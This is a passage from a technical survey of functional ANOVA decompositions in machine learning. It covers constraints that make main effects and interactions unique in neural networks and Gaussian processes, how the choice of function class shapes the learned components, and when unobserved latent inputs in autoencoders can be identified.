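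The sigmoid unit can have this problem too. If few data points lie to the right of a step, $\eta$ is close to zero and $c$ becomes very large. The researchers therefore replace each input by its rank, which makes its distribution nearly uniform. Park and colleagues' version for decision trees uses a hard step, the limit of the sigmoid unit as $\gamma$ goes to zero, and needs no such preprocessing.

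Unique components can still be implausible. On CelebA, a tensor product network that predicted gender from other attributes treated the absence of a beard as evidence for "male". Requiring certain effects to be monotone reversed this effect and lowered accuracy only from 98.5 to 98.4 per cent.

### Learning which components to include

A tensor product network needs a list of components before training. With 699 inputs there are 243,951 pairs, so Park and colleagues first used another method to select 500 of them. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) makes the list part of what the model learns. Each unit has its own set of inputs, and a random sampling algorithm adds, removes and changes units and their inputs. One kind of step adds a new unit with an existing unit's inputs plus one more. The original unit stays, so the search can reach a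 higher-order interaction without losing what the model has already fitted.

In the Bayesian tensor product network, the posterior distribution of every component provably concentrates around the true one as data accumulate. In a test with 50 inputs, where listing all three-way interactions would take 19,600 extra components, the selection scores for three-way interactions were 0.740, 0.966 and 0.661 on three functions. On Madelon, a classification data set with 500 inputs, the Bayesian network scored 0.854 and the ordinary version 0.587, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The most important component was an interaction of four inputs. On a credit data set, the ordinary version was slightly better, at 0.802 against 0.793. The Bayesian network's sampling algorithm cannot work on small batches of data, which limits its use on large data sets.

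### Moving main effects out after training

Lengerich and colleagues leave training unchanged and correct the components afterwards, using a procedure they call purification. It applies to functions that are constant on the cells of a grid, such as sums of decision trees, so each interaction is a table. The algorithm subtracts each row's average from that row and adds it to the main effect of the row's input. It then does the same for the columns, and finally moves the averages of the main effects into the constant. Each amount subtracted from one component is added to another, so no prediction changes.

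For two yes/no inputs that are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the table for $x_1 \text{ AND } x_2$ changes as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14&-\tfrac14\\-\tfrac14&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each main effect is $-\tfrac14$ or $\tfrac14$, and the constant is $\tfrac14$. OR gives the same interaction table with the signs reversed.

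One pass is enough with equal weights. When the inputs depend on each other, correcting the columns disturbs the rows, and the algorithm has to repeat. Suppose the two inputs agree 80 per cent of the time. After the first correction of the rows, the column averages are off by 0.16, then the row averages by 0.096, then the columns by 0.058. Each error is 0.6 times the last, and 0.6 is the correlation between the inputs. The table converges to

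$$\begin{pmatrix}0.1&-0.4\\-0.4&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Lengerich and colleagues state that the remaining error halves at every step for any weights, but the error in this example shrinks more slowly. With a correlation of 0.95, a tenfold reduction would take about 45 steps, which is still little computation for a table. In their experiments with random tables and weights, the first iteration moved almost all of the mass.

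In models of real data, purification made some main effects more jagged, because the jaggedness had been hidden in the interactions. One suggested remedy is to smooth the interactions during training.

Unlike a table's averages, a network's averages need numerical integration. Park and colleagues estimate that correcting all components up to order $d$ at all $n$ training points takes time proportional to $d\,n^d$. For a pair of inputs in the California data, that means averaging over about 21,000 points at each of 21,000 points. A 100 by 100 grid needs only 10,000 evaluations per pair, but the result is approximate.

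Main effects can be separated from an interaction by fitting instead of integration. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023) describes a method that fits a sum of two one-input spline curves to a fitted interaction's predictions on the training data, then moves those curves into the main effects. The method works with dependent inputs because it uses the input combinations that occur in the data. According to the paper, EBM, a widely used program for additive models with interactions, omits this step.

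In *SCAN*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) train a network without constraints and then correct it quickly. Each unit applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum of one-input step functions, and training concentrates the weights on a few inputs. After training, they set the small weights to zero, which can change the predictions slightly, and then apply the alternating averages. Averaging a unit never makes it depend on a new input, so the correction only has to cover the input sets found in training and their subsets. With 100 inputs, the correction took a few seconds. They applied the model to 12,502 gene-expression measurements to predict how breast cancers respond to treatment.

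### Splitting a network that has no components

The remaining option is to start from one ordinary network for the whole function. *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) uses the fact that a network's last layer is linear in the outputs of its last hidden layer. The method feeds the network inputs in which only one feature varies and all others are zero or at a baseline value, and records the hidden outputs. These outputs span the space of predictions attributed to that feature. A second run, in which every feature except that one varies, gives a reference space. The method then projects the network's predictions onto the first space parallel to the second, which removes whatever the two spaces share.

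On a synthetic test with known component functions, the recovered functions scored 0.989 for agreement with the true ones, compared with 0.966 for a standard method based on Shapley values. But the recovered functions depend on the baseline and need not average to zero, and all interactions end up in a single remainder. Setting all the other features to a baseline may also produce inputs unlike any in the training data.

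*Semi-Structured Distributional Regression* (2020) applies a related projection during training to the last hidden layer of a network used alongside a linear model. The projection subtracts from the layer's outputs everything that a linear function of the chosen inputs could explain. The network then cannot fit a linear effect of those inputs, whatever its earlier layers compute. This separates the linear model from the network but does not split the network itself into parts.

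### Exactness, cost and freedom of architecture

| | Constraint trained in | Constraint built in | Correction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactness | within a tolerance | exact for the chosen input distribution | exact for trees, numerical for most networks |
| Extra cost | integrals at every training step | one average per unit and input | averages after training |
| Architecture | any network for each component | products of one-input units | any |
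| Dependent inputs | needs integrals weighted by the joint density | treats inputs as independent | joint weights possible |

Correcting the function after training offers the most freedom, and for a single fitted function it gives the same answer as a constraint during training. But it cannot change which function training found. Park and colleagues applied the correction to the additive and basis models on the California data and again measured the stability of the main effects of latitude and longitude. The scores, where lower means more stable, were 0.067 and 0.104 for latitude, against 0.006 for the tensor product network, and 0.094 and 0.103 for longitude, against 0.015.

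All three models now had unique components, so the remaining gap came from the fitted functions. Park and colleagues attribute it to the instability of deep networks. The size of the gap supports this explanation, because the corrected additive model was about eleven times less stable for latitude, whereas removing the constraint from the tensor product network raised its overall score by only 69 per cent. These figures measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the instability in these models would remain under any rule for splitting the function, and that a smaller, smoother function class does more to remove it.

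## How the function class changes the learned decomposition

An analyst who corrects a network's components after training replaces them with averages of the fitted function. These averages may lie outside the network's function class, so a ReLU network can compute a function exactly but be unable to compute that function's main effects exactly.

### The components of one ReLU unit

Take again the single hidden unit $f(z,c) = \max(0, z+c)$, with $z$ and $c$ independent and uniform on $[-1,1]$. Its average over $c$ is $(z+1)^2/4$, and averaging that over $z$ gives the constant $f_0 = \tfrac13$. The components are therefore

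$$f_z = \tfrac14(z+1)^2 - \tfrac13,\qquad f_c = \tfrac14(c+1)^2 - \tfrac13,\qquad f_{zc} = \tfrac12|z+c| - \tfrac14(z^2+c^2) - \tfrac16.$$

The last formula uses $\max(0,t) = (t+|t|)/2$. The variance of $f$ is $\tfrac29$ and each main effect has variance $\tfrac4{45}$, which gives the earlier shares of 40, 40 and 20 per cent.

All three components are curved, but the curved parts cancel in the sum, so the function is flat on either side of one crease. With $x=(z+1)/2$, the quadratic is $x^2$ on $[0,1]$, so the earlier approximation with 64 evenly spaced kinks applies, and its largest error is 0.00006.

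The interaction network must represent the crease and both quadratics. With 64 units, it can use one for $\max(0,z+c)$ and 31 for a piecewise linear approximation to each quadratic. If the main-effect networks use the same approximations, the errors cancel and the sum equals $\max(0,z+c)$ exactly. The interaction's average over either input then differs from zero by less than 0.0003. So networks of the size that Märtens and Yau used can nearly satisfy the constraint here, if training finds such weights.

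The curvature comes from the creases of the ReLU units. A unit $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1z+w_2c+b)$ with $w_2\neq0$ adds $a w_1^2/(2|w_2|)$ to the second derivative of the main effect at every $z$ where its crease crosses the square. For $\max(0,z+c)$ this is $\tfrac12$ everywhere. In the earlier pure interaction, $|z+c|-|z-c|$, one crease adds 1 and the other subtracts 1, so the curvatures cancel. This function equals $2\,\mathrm{sign}(zc)\min(|z|,|c|)$.

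### Classes that contain their own components

Whether the components leave the class also depends on the input distribution. If $c$ takes only the values $c_1,\dots,c_m$, equally often, the average of $\max(0,z+c)$ over $c$ is

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \max(0,z+c_i),$$

which is a ReLU network with $m$ units. The same argument works for any activation. It covers a covariate with two stimulants, averages over observed data and averages over a grid. For all of these distributions, networks of unlimited width contain the components of every function they compute. The price is width, since 500 observed values of $c$ can turn one unit into 500.

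A short list of well-chosen values can also stand in for a continuous average. For Softplus and uniform $c$, the exact average is $\tfrac12\big(P(z+1)-P(z-1)\big)$, where $P$ is an integral of Softplus. No Softplus network with one hidden layer computes it, because its second derivative has simple poles as a function of a complex variable, while the second derivative of a Softplus unit has only double poles. Yet the three-unit network

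$$\tfrac1{18}\big[5\,\mathrm{Softplus}(z-0.775)+8\,\mathrm{Softplus}(z)+5\,\mathrm{Softplus}(z+0.775)\big]$$

matches it to within 0.00005 on the whole interval.

Sine units can represent the parts of the decomposition exactly. Averaging $\sin(wz+vc+b)$ over $c$ gives $\frac{\sin v}{v}\sin(wz+b)$, which is a sine unit with the same frequency in $z$ and a smaller output weight. The interaction in $\sin(z+c)$ is $\sin(z+c)-0.841\sin z-0.841\sin c$, which three sine units compute exactly. At $v=\pi$ the factor $\sin v/v$ is zero, so $\sin(\pi z+\pi c)$ has no main effects.

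| One hidden unit | Average over $c$ | Interaction's share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(z+c)$ | $(z+1)^2/4$ | 20% |
| $\mathrm{Softplus}(z+c)$ | difference of two integrals of Softplus | 3% |
| $\sin(z+c)$ | $0.841\sin z$ | 3% |
| $\sin(\pi z+\pi c)$ | 0 | 100% |

Softplus bends so gently on this range that a unit with both input weights equal to 1 is almost purely additive. Sharpening Softplus raises the interaction's share towards ReLU's 20 per cent. An interaction network with small initial weights is therefore even closer to a sum of main effects with Softplus than with ReLU.

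The components of a sum of decision trees are also sums of decision trees, because averaging a function that is constant on boxes gives another such function. According to *Neural-ANOVA*, earlier methods relied on random forests and Fourier functions for this reason. *Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models* (2024) describes a network that passes each input through a shared set of cosines with fixed frequencies and trains only the output weights. The model is equivalent to a sum of one-input Gaussian processes, up to the accuracy of the cosine approximation.

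A Gaussian process with the constrained product kernel contains its components by construction, since its posterior mean splits exactly into one function per component. An ordinary squared exponential kernel in two inputs narrowly fails to contain its components. Averaging $k(z,z_i)\,k(c,c_i)$ over $c$ gives a multiple of $k(z,z_i)$, a smooth bump in $z$, but the two-input RKHS contains no nonzero function that is constant in $c$.

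*Neural-ANOVA* changes the network's function class so that the integrals become exact. For two inputs, it trains a network $N$ so that the mixed derivative $\partial^2N/\partial z\,\partial c$ fits the data, and that derivative is the model. Integrating over $c$ then only requires values of $\partial N/\partial z$ at the two ends of the interval. If $N = \max(0,z+c)^3/6$, the model is $\max(0,z+c)$ and its average over $c$ is

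$$\tfrac12\Big[\tfrac{\partial N}{\partial z}(z,1)-\tfrac{\partial N}{\partial z}(z,-1)\Big] = \tfrac14(z+1)^2.$$

Averaging over all five inputs takes 32 evaluations of the network, compared with at least 10,000 for a standard numerical method. On a three-input test function, the network-based method estimated that the three components that matter account for 30.5, 43.9 and 25.6 per cent of the variance. The exact shares are 31.4, 44.2 and 24.4 per cent.

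This method rules out ReLU, because the mixed derivative of a piecewise linear function is zero wherever it exists. In the experiments, ReLU lost much of its expressive power, while units that apply a power to the ReLU output worked well. With exact integrals, training on a test function with seven inputs took 858 seconds, compared with 121 for an ordinary network, and the test error on a concrete-strength data set was 0.103, compared with 0.074.

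### How far the components can move

When the inputs are independent, the sum-to-zero constraint limits how much the function class can change a decomposition. The decomposition is linear, so the components of $f-g$ are the differences between the components of $f$ and $g$. They are also orthogonal, so

$$\|f-g\|_2^2 = \sum_S \|f_S-g_S\|_2^2,$$

with all distances weighted by the input distribution. If a network and a Gaussian process differ by 0.02 in this distance, no component can differ by more than 0.02, whatever the two function classes are. For the $L^1$ distance the bounds are looser, with a factor of 2 for main effects and 4 for the interaction. Without the constraint there is no bound at all, since identical functions can have entirely different parts.

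The bound requires the two functions to be close over the whole input distribution, which closeness on the data doesn't guarantee. Suppose every measurement has $z+c>0$. Then $z+c$ and $\max(0,z+c)$ fit the data equally well. Over the whole square, though, the variance of $z+c$ is split equally between the two main effects, with no interaction, while $\max(0,z+c)$ has 40 per cent of its variance in each main effect and 20 per cent in the interaction. The learned decomposition therefore depends on how the model extrapolates into the half of the square without data.

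### The comparison with a Gaussian process

Märtens and Yau fitted a Gaussian process and neural networks to 500 synthetic data points and compared the components as functions. The Gaussian process was the decomposition of Märtens and colleagues, which builds the constraint into its kernel. The networks had one hidden layer of 64 units, with either ReLU or Softplus, and they trained each version once with the constraint and once without it. They plotted $f_z$ as a curve and $f_{zc}$ as five curves, for $c=-2,-1,0,1,2$, and shaded the $L^1$ distance between each network curve and the corresponding Gaussian process posterior mean.

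The activation made much less difference than the constraint. For both activations, the distances were small with the constraint and large without it. The bound above explains why, if all the models fitted the data about equally well. Their other synthetic tests used noise with standard deviation 0.05. At that level, a fit to 500 points with about 20 effective parameters has a typical error of $0.05\sqrt{20/500} = 0.01$, which is more than 150 times the error from replacing a quadratic main effect with 64 straight segments. An experiment of this size could therefore also hardly detect that the quadratic lies outside the ReLU class.

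However, the large distances without the constraint are partly a result of the design. The Gaussian process had to satisfy the constraint and the unconstrained networks did not, so they were bound to assign variation differently. Correcting the unconstrained networks after training to satisfy the constraint would have shown how much of the distance came from the missing constraint and how much from the fitted functions. An unconstrained Gaussian process would have been a useful fourth model, because Gaussian processes need the constraint too. When Lu and colleagues fitted one without it, nine runs produced three different solutions.

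Märtens and Yau suggest that one could, in some sense, consider the Gaussian process decomposition a "golden standard", because it satisfies the constraint exactly for any choice of kernel parameters, whereas the trained networks satisfy it only approximately. Satisfying the constraint exactly does not make the components correct. In the earlier test by Durrande and colleagues, three kernels all did so, but the squared exponential assigned a quarter of the variance to components that involve two nearly irrelevant inputs.

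The data were synthetic, so the true components were available as a reference. The distance to the Gaussian process cannot show which of two models is closer to the truth, and it stays small if both make the same mistake. The experiment used one data set, one sample size and one network width, and Märtens and Yau do not state which function generated the data. The result supports using the constraint, but it is not enough to rank the function classes.

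### Corners and jumps in the true function

A smooth kernel is at a disadvantage when the true function has corners, but which part of the decomposition is affected depends on the direction of the corner. Suppose a smooth model fits $\max(0,z+c)$ and rounds off the crease as if it had blurred the function with a Gaussian of standard deviation 0.1. The error on the crease is 0.04, but the error averaged over $c$ is 0.0025 for almost every $z$, falling to about half of that at the ends of the interval. Because this average barely depends on $z$, most of it goes into the constant and the main effect hardly changes. Almost all of the error is in the interaction.

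If the truth is $\max(0,z)$ instead, the corner is in the main effect, and the same rounding distorts that curve directly. ReLU networks have an advantage in both cases because one unit produces the whole crease. For the slanted crease, though, they must approximate main effects that a smooth kernel fits easily.

One of the two features in the opening illustration of Märtens and Yau's paper has a bend of this kind. Apart from noise, it equals $\sin z+0.2c$ for $z<0$, with an extra term $0.2\,c\sin z$ for $z>0$, and both inputs are uniform on $[-2,2]$. The slope in $z$ jumps at $z=0$ by an amount proportional to $c$. Since $c$ averages to zero, the bend belongs entirely to the interaction. The extra term also raises the main effect of $c$ from $0.2c$ to $0.27c$.

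*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) tested how much the model class matters when the true curves are known. It compared additive models, which have only main effects, so no part of the function could be assigned to an interaction. The models included penalised splines, which are smooth, and three that can jump: EBM, FLAM (which fits flat steps with a penalty on each jump), and a version of the tree-boosting program XGBoost. Across ten real data sets, the four were almost equally accurate, with average scores between 86.4 and 86.6 on a scale where guessing gives 50.

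The fitted curves nevertheless differed. One dataset on deaths in intensive care used the average, 332, in place of missing values of a measure of lung function. Doctors usually skip this measurement for healthier patients, so the risk of death drops sharply at exactly 332. EBM and FLAM showed the drop, but the spline could not, and its curve was distorted between 300 and 600. The tree models also showed dips in risk just above blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, where doctors probably begin more aggressive treatment, but the spline and FLAM did not.

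Chang and colleagues then kept the real inputs but generated new outcomes from a fitted model of each kind, so the true curves were smooth in some data sets and jumpy in others. Each method recovered the curves best when its own kind of model had generated the outcomes. The tree models learned a jump at a blood pressure of 225 when the true curve was smooth. The researchers scored each method from 0 for the worst recovery to 100 for the best and kept its lowest score over all the generators. Averaged over six data sets, these lowest scores were 53.8 for FLAM, 52.2 for XGBoost, 38.1 for EBM and 35.1 for the spline.

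The study included neither neural networks nor Gaussian processes with the kernels discussed here. But a smoothing spline is the posterior mean of a particular Gaussian process, so the spline's result is the closest available evidence of how a smooth prior affects the estimate when the true function has jumps. High accuracy was also a less reliable sign of correct curves for the spline than for any other model in the study.

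### Networks and Gaussian processes on real data

Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles*, compared neural additive models with the orthogonal additive kernel. They gave the network a Gaussian prior on its weights, with a separate strength for each input's subnetwork, and learned these strengths during training. A large strength switches an input off. To measure uncertainty, they replaced the trained network with its linear approximation around the final weights, which gives each component its own error band, as in a Gaussian process. On synthetic data with a known additive structure, both this network and the Gaussian process ignored an input that had no effect.

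The table shows four of the 14 real data sets, with main effects only. The score is the negative log-likelihood on test data, which penalises both wrong predictions and wrong uncertainties, so lower is better.

| Data set | Ordinary additive network | Bayesian additive network | Orthogonal additive kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 3.46 | 3.25 | 3.19 |
| Robot arm (kin8nm) | −0.18 | −0.20 | 0.09 |
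| Naval propulsion | −3.87 | −7.24 | −8.93 |
| Wine quality | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.14 |

The Bayesian network and the Gaussian process each scored better on seven of the 14 data sets, and the difference was often smaller than the standard error. The ordinary network beat the Gaussian process on only three. Both networks are sums of one subnetwork per input, so much of the Bayesian network's improvement came from its prior and its treatment of uncertainty. With interactions added, the Gaussian process scored better on eight data sets and the network on six, although the network could use only ten pairs of inputs. These scores measure prediction, and equal scores do not imply equal components, as Chang and colleagues showed with additive models.

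The list of allowed components is also part of the function class, and changing it can change the main effects. Park and colleagues fitted California house prices twice with their constrained network. With main effects only, latitude was the most important input, followed by longitude with 0.91 of latitude's importance. With pairwise interactions added, average occupancy was the most important, the interaction of latitude and longitude had 0.35 of its importance, and latitude alone had 0.26. With independent inputs and enough data, adding interactions should not change the main effects, because the constraint already makes the main effects the best additive approximation. Latitude and longitude are closely related in California, which probably explains part of the change.

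Function classes also differ in how they fill gaps in the data. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) combines straight-line and smooth cubic splines at three resolutions in each main effect and pairwise interaction, so the model can represent both corners and smooth curves. The researchers used a search procedure to choose difficult connected regions in 40 regression data sets, held those regions out, and tested on them. The error rose less for the splines than for LightGBM, which uses decision trees, and the difference was statistically significant. This supports a smooth additive class where data are missing, but the researchers did not check whether the splines had found the right components.

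### Time and memory

Märtens and Yau also compared how much time and memory the two approaches need as the number of measured features grows. They kept the number of data points at 500 and varied the number of features from 10 to 200. Both programs used PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, on a desktop computer. The neural decomposition needed far less time and memory, even though the Gaussian process used inducing points, a small set of representative inputs, to save time. The time and memory the Gaussian process needed grew in proportion to the number of features, and it needed too much memory to be fitted on a laptop even with a moderate number of them.

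If the networks share their hidden layer across features, each new feature adds 65 parameters to each of the three networks, or 195 in all. In the Gaussian process, each feature has its own component variances and therefore its own kernel matrix. For 500 points, one full matrix takes 2 megabytes, so 200 features take 400 megabytes, before counting anything else stored during training. Inducing points shrink the matrices, but each feature still needs its own set. If all features used the same kernel, one matrix would be enough, but the model could no longer shrink the interaction for one gene and keep it for another.

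More inputs have the opposite effect, because each component needs its own network, and Park and colleagues note that the number of these networks grows exponentially. Sharing units between components helps. On an online news data set with 58 inputs, their constrained model with only main effects took 65 seconds to train, and a version with shared units took 10. The orthogonal additive kernel avoids the problem because computing it doesn't require listing its terms. Networks therefore suit a model with two inputs and thousands of genes as outputs, while a Gaussian process suits a single output with dozens of inputs and a few thousand data points.

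## Decompositions with unobserved inputs

The gene expression model of Märtens and Yau infers a latent (unmeasured) input $z$, the position of a cell along its immune response. The model is a variational autoencoder, in which a decoder network computes data from $z$ and an encoder network estimates which values of $z$ could have produced a given data point. In a Gaussian process latent variable model, such as the one by Märtens and colleagues, a Gaussian process replaces the decoder. Both models give $z$ a standard Gaussian prior.

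The sum-to-zero constraint makes the components unique for a given function of given inputs, but here the inputs are unobserved and can change too. Märtens and Yau note that they aim to make the decomposition identifiable, not the whole autoencoder. Suppose a map $m$ leaves the distribution of $z$ unchanged. Then $f(z)$ and $f(m(z))$ have the same distribution, so the decoders $f$ and $f\circ m$ fit any amount of data equally well, even though their components can be very different.

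### The rotation example

Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent standard Gaussians and let the output be $z_1z_2$. This is a pure interaction. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_1z_2 = \frac{u_1^2-u_2^2}{2}.$$

The joint density of $z_1$ and $z_2$ depends only on the distance from the origin, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent standard Gaussians. In terms of $u$, the output has no interaction and two main effects, $(u_1^2-1)/2$ and $-(u_2^2-1)/2$, each with half of the variance. The splits in $z$ and in $u$ both satisfy the sum-to-zero constraint and give the same output distribution.

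After a rotation by an angle $\varphi$, the interaction accounts for a share $\cos^2 2\varphi$ of the variance. This share is 100 per cent with no rotation, 75 per cent at 15 degrees, 50 per cent at 22.5 degrees and 0 at 45 degrees, so the data are compatible with any share.

The variance shares stay the same if we reorder the latent inputs, or stretch or bend each one separately with an invertible function. Each component still takes the same values at corresponding points, although the plotted curves may look different. The shares change only when the new inputs mix the old ones.

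Mixing is possible even with one latent input if there is also a covariate. Let $c$ be $-1$ for one stimulant and $1$ for the other, and suppose that, apart from noise, gene A has expression $z$, the latent input, and gene B has expression $zc$. Like $z$, the variable $w = zc$ is standard Gaussian under both stimulants. Since $c^2=1$, gene A has expression $wc$ and gene B has expression $w$, so gene A now has the interaction and gene B has the main effect. In the immune-cell data, the measurement times could be used to distinguish $z$ from $w$, since $z$ should increase with time under both stimulants.

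### How each model treats a rotation

The first layer of an ordinary network decoder computes $Wz+b$. If $z = Ru$ for a rotation $R$, a layer with weights $WR$ and input $u$ computes exactly the same hidden values, whatever the activation function. The rotation also preserves the sum of the squared weights, so weight decay does not favour one set of axes either.

In a decomposed decoder, the variation in the example has to move from the interaction network to the two main-effect networks. Märtens and Yau's model has switches that let it drop components, and the prior on these switches makes a single interaction nine times as probable as two main effects. The prior would favour the interaction just as strongly if the data had come from $(u_1^2-u_2^2)/2$, where two main effects would be the correct decomposition.

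Märtens and Yau tested a model with two latent inputs on synthetic data from two experimental batches. The decomposed model found latent positions in which the batches overlapped, while an ordinary conditional autoencoder and a linear version did not fully remove the difference between batches. However, within each batch, all 25 features were sums of a function of $z_1$ and a function of $z_2$, so the test does not show how the model would treat a product such as $z_1z_2$.

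The squared exponential kernel with one length-scale for all latent inputs is isotropic, meaning it depends only on the distance between two points. Rotating the latent inputs preserves these distances, so it leaves the likelihood unchanged (*Rotation Invariant Householder Parameterization for Bayesian PCA*, 2019). *Covariate dimension reduction for survival data* (2014) describes infinitely many equivalent representations of the same data set and removes this ambiguity by fixing some latent coordinates at zero. *A general framework for modeling Gaussian process with qualitative and quantitative factors* (2026) proves that, for isotropic kernels, a convention of this kind leaves exactly one representation.

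Such a convention makes the answer unique but not necessarily correct. *Dimensionality Detection and Integration of Multiple Data Sources via the GP-LVM* (2013) rotates the latent space until a chosen data point lies on the first axis. With this rule, the interaction's share in the rotation example would depend on which data point the analyst listed first.

An additive kernel is not invariant to rotations of the latent inputs. For example, the sum of two squared exponential kernels with length-scale 1, one for each latent input, equals $2e^{-1/2} = 1.21$ between the points $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. A 45-degree rotation moves the second point to $(\sqrt2,0)$, and the value becomes $e^{-1}+1 = 1.37$. The product of the two kernels is isotropic and equals 0.37 in both cases. Similarly, an additive decoder $f_1(u_1)+f_2(u_2)$ can represent $(u_1^2-u_2^2)/2$ but not $z_1z_2$, which is the same function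 in coordinates rotated by 45 degrees.

Additivity is not enough to identify the unobserved inputs if the functions are linear, because a linear function is still linear, and therefore additive, after its inputs are rotated. This is an old problem in factor analysis, which explains data as linear combinations of a few Gaussian factors. According to *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023), the rotation is identifiable when the factors are not Gaussian.

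### The general impossibility result

Independent component analysis tries to recover independent latent inputs, called sources, from data $x = f(s)$. This fails in general when the mixing function $f$ is nonlinear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if $f$ is unrestricted.

One construction, which goes back to Georges Darmois, needs only the distribution of the data. For two observed variables, let

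$$s_1 = P(X_1\le x_1),\qquad s_2 = P(X_2\le x_2\mid X_1=x_1).$$

The variable $s_2$ is uniform on $[0,1]$ whatever the value of $x_1$, so $s_1$ and $s_2$ are independent. They are a valid pair of sources, but $s_1$ is just a rescaled copy of the first measurement. Swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives another valid pair.

The other construction generalises the rotation example. Rotating each point of a two-dimensional standard Gaussian by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin leaves the distribution unchanged. Every choice of angle function gives a different decoder. For sources with other smooth densities, one can transform each source into a Gaussian, rotate, and transform back.

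The two ways to avoid this result are to restrict the distribution of the latent inputs and to restrict the function class. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, compared several classes. Linear maps are identifiable up to the order and scale of the sources if at most one source is Gaussian. The same is true of conformal maps, which preserve angles, under mild further conditions on the sources. Maps whose partial derivatives are orthogonal vectors are identifiable only in a weaker, local sense, and volume-preserving maps are not identifiable even in that sense. All of these classes include rotations, so the rotation example still applies to each of them under the usual Gaussian prior.

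### Piecewise affine decoders

Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, assume that the decoder is piecewise affine, as every ReLU network is, and has at least as many outputs as latent inputs. They also assume that the prior is a Gaussian mixture, meaning that each data point belongs to one of several hidden groups and $z$ is Gaussian within each group. The noise must have a known distribution, but the number of groups can be unknown.

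Roughly, the proof uses regions of the output that come from only one affine piece. In such a region, the density of the noise-free data is a Gaussian mixture. Gaussian mixture densities are analytic, so the density on a small region determines the whole mixture. Two latent distributions that produce the same data distribution can therefore differ only by an invertible affine map. Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it and gives a stronger result.

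| Condition | What the data determine |
|---|---|
| Some region of outputs has a single $z$ behind each output, and outputs with infinitely many are negligible | distribution of $z$, up to an affine map |
| The decoder is continuous and one-to-one | decoder too, up to the same affine map |
| The coordinates of $z$ are independent within each group, and the ratio of their variances between some two groups differs for every coordinate | both, up to order, scale and shift |

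The decoder $|x|$ violates the condition in the first row. If all groups have equal size and variance, groups centred at $-2$, $-1$ and $3$ give the same output distribution as groups centred at $-2$, $1$ and $3$, but no affine map turns one set of centres into the other.

An affine map can mix the latent inputs, so only the last row protects a decomposition with several of them. Suppose both groups have mean zero, with variances 1 and 1 in the first group and 4 and 9 in the second. A 45-degree rotation gives the second group variances of 6.5 and a covariance of 2.5 in absolute value, so its coordinates are no longer independent. If the second group's variances were both 4, the rotation could not be detected.

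A standard Gaussian prior is a mixture with one group, so it cannot meet the last condition. Kivva and colleagues show that, with this prior, a continuous, one-to-one decoder is identifiable up to an orthogonal transformation (a rotation or a reflection). For a ReLU decoder with one latent input, only the sign of $z$ is undetermined. With two stimulants, the sign is undetermined separately for each, which is the ambiguity of genes A and B.

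Kivva and colleagues trained a mixture-prior autoencoder ten times on images of handwritten digits. With ReLU activations, the average correlation between the latent coordinates of different runs was 0.70, and a linear alignment raised it to 0.91. The runs therefore agreed fairly well up to a linear map, but main effects and interactions calculated from their individual coordinates could still differ.

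The theorem does not cover Softplus decoders because they are not piecewise affine. *Latent Class Mixed Model Variational Autoencoders for Scalable Phenotyping of Health Trajectories* (2026) describes the same obstacle for its decoder, which uses ELU, an activation that is curved for negative inputs. The model also learns its noise variance, while the theorem assumes the variance is known.

Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, allows decoders that are discontinuous or not one-to-one, and replaces the conditions in the first two rows with three others:

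- No two combinations of an affine piece and a group produce the same Gaussian in the output.
- Every affine piece has a boundary in the output space where it is the only piece to appear or the only one to disappear.
- No affine map except the identity leaves the latent mixture unchanged.

The data then determine the latent distribution and the decoder up to one affine map. If the coordinates are also independent within each group, only their order, scale and shift remain undetermined. The decoder $|x|$ still fails, because both of its pieces end at the same output, zero. A standard Gaussian prior also fails, because rotations leave it unchanged.

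Wu also studied mixtures that are almost symmetric. In a family of one-dimensional examples, the sample size needed to tell the true decoder from a competitor grew from 29 to 29,211 as the distance from symmetry shrank from 0.64 to 0.02. The theorem assumes the same number of latent inputs and outputs, so it does not apply directly to one latent input and 7,500 genes.

### Additive decoders

The theorem in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) requires the decoder to be a sum of functions of separate blocks of latent inputs. It assumes almost nothing about the latent distribution, and the latent inputs may even depend on each other.

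For two blocks of one input each, the main step is short. Let $f(z) = f_1(z_1)+f_2(z_2)$ be the true decoder and $\hat f(w)$ an additive decoder that reproduces the data exactly, so that $\hat f(w) = f(v(w))$ for some map $v$. Since $\hat f$ is additive, its mixed derivative is zero:

$$0 = \sum_{i=1}^{2}\Big(f_i'(v_i)\,\partial_1\partial_2 v_i + f_i''(v_i)\,\partial_1 v_i\,\partial_2 v_i\Big).$$

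Each of $f_1', f_1'', f_2', f_2''$ is a vector with one entry per output. If these four vectors are linearly independent at every point, all their coefficients must be zero, so $\partial_1v_i\,\partial_2v_i = 0$. Each true input then depends on only one learned input.

Lachapelle and colleagues call this condition sufficient nonlinearity. It requires at least four outputs for two blocks of one input each, and at least ten for two blocks of two inputs each. To extend the result from single points to the whole latent space, they also assume that the latent values form a connected region and that the function for each block is one-to-one.

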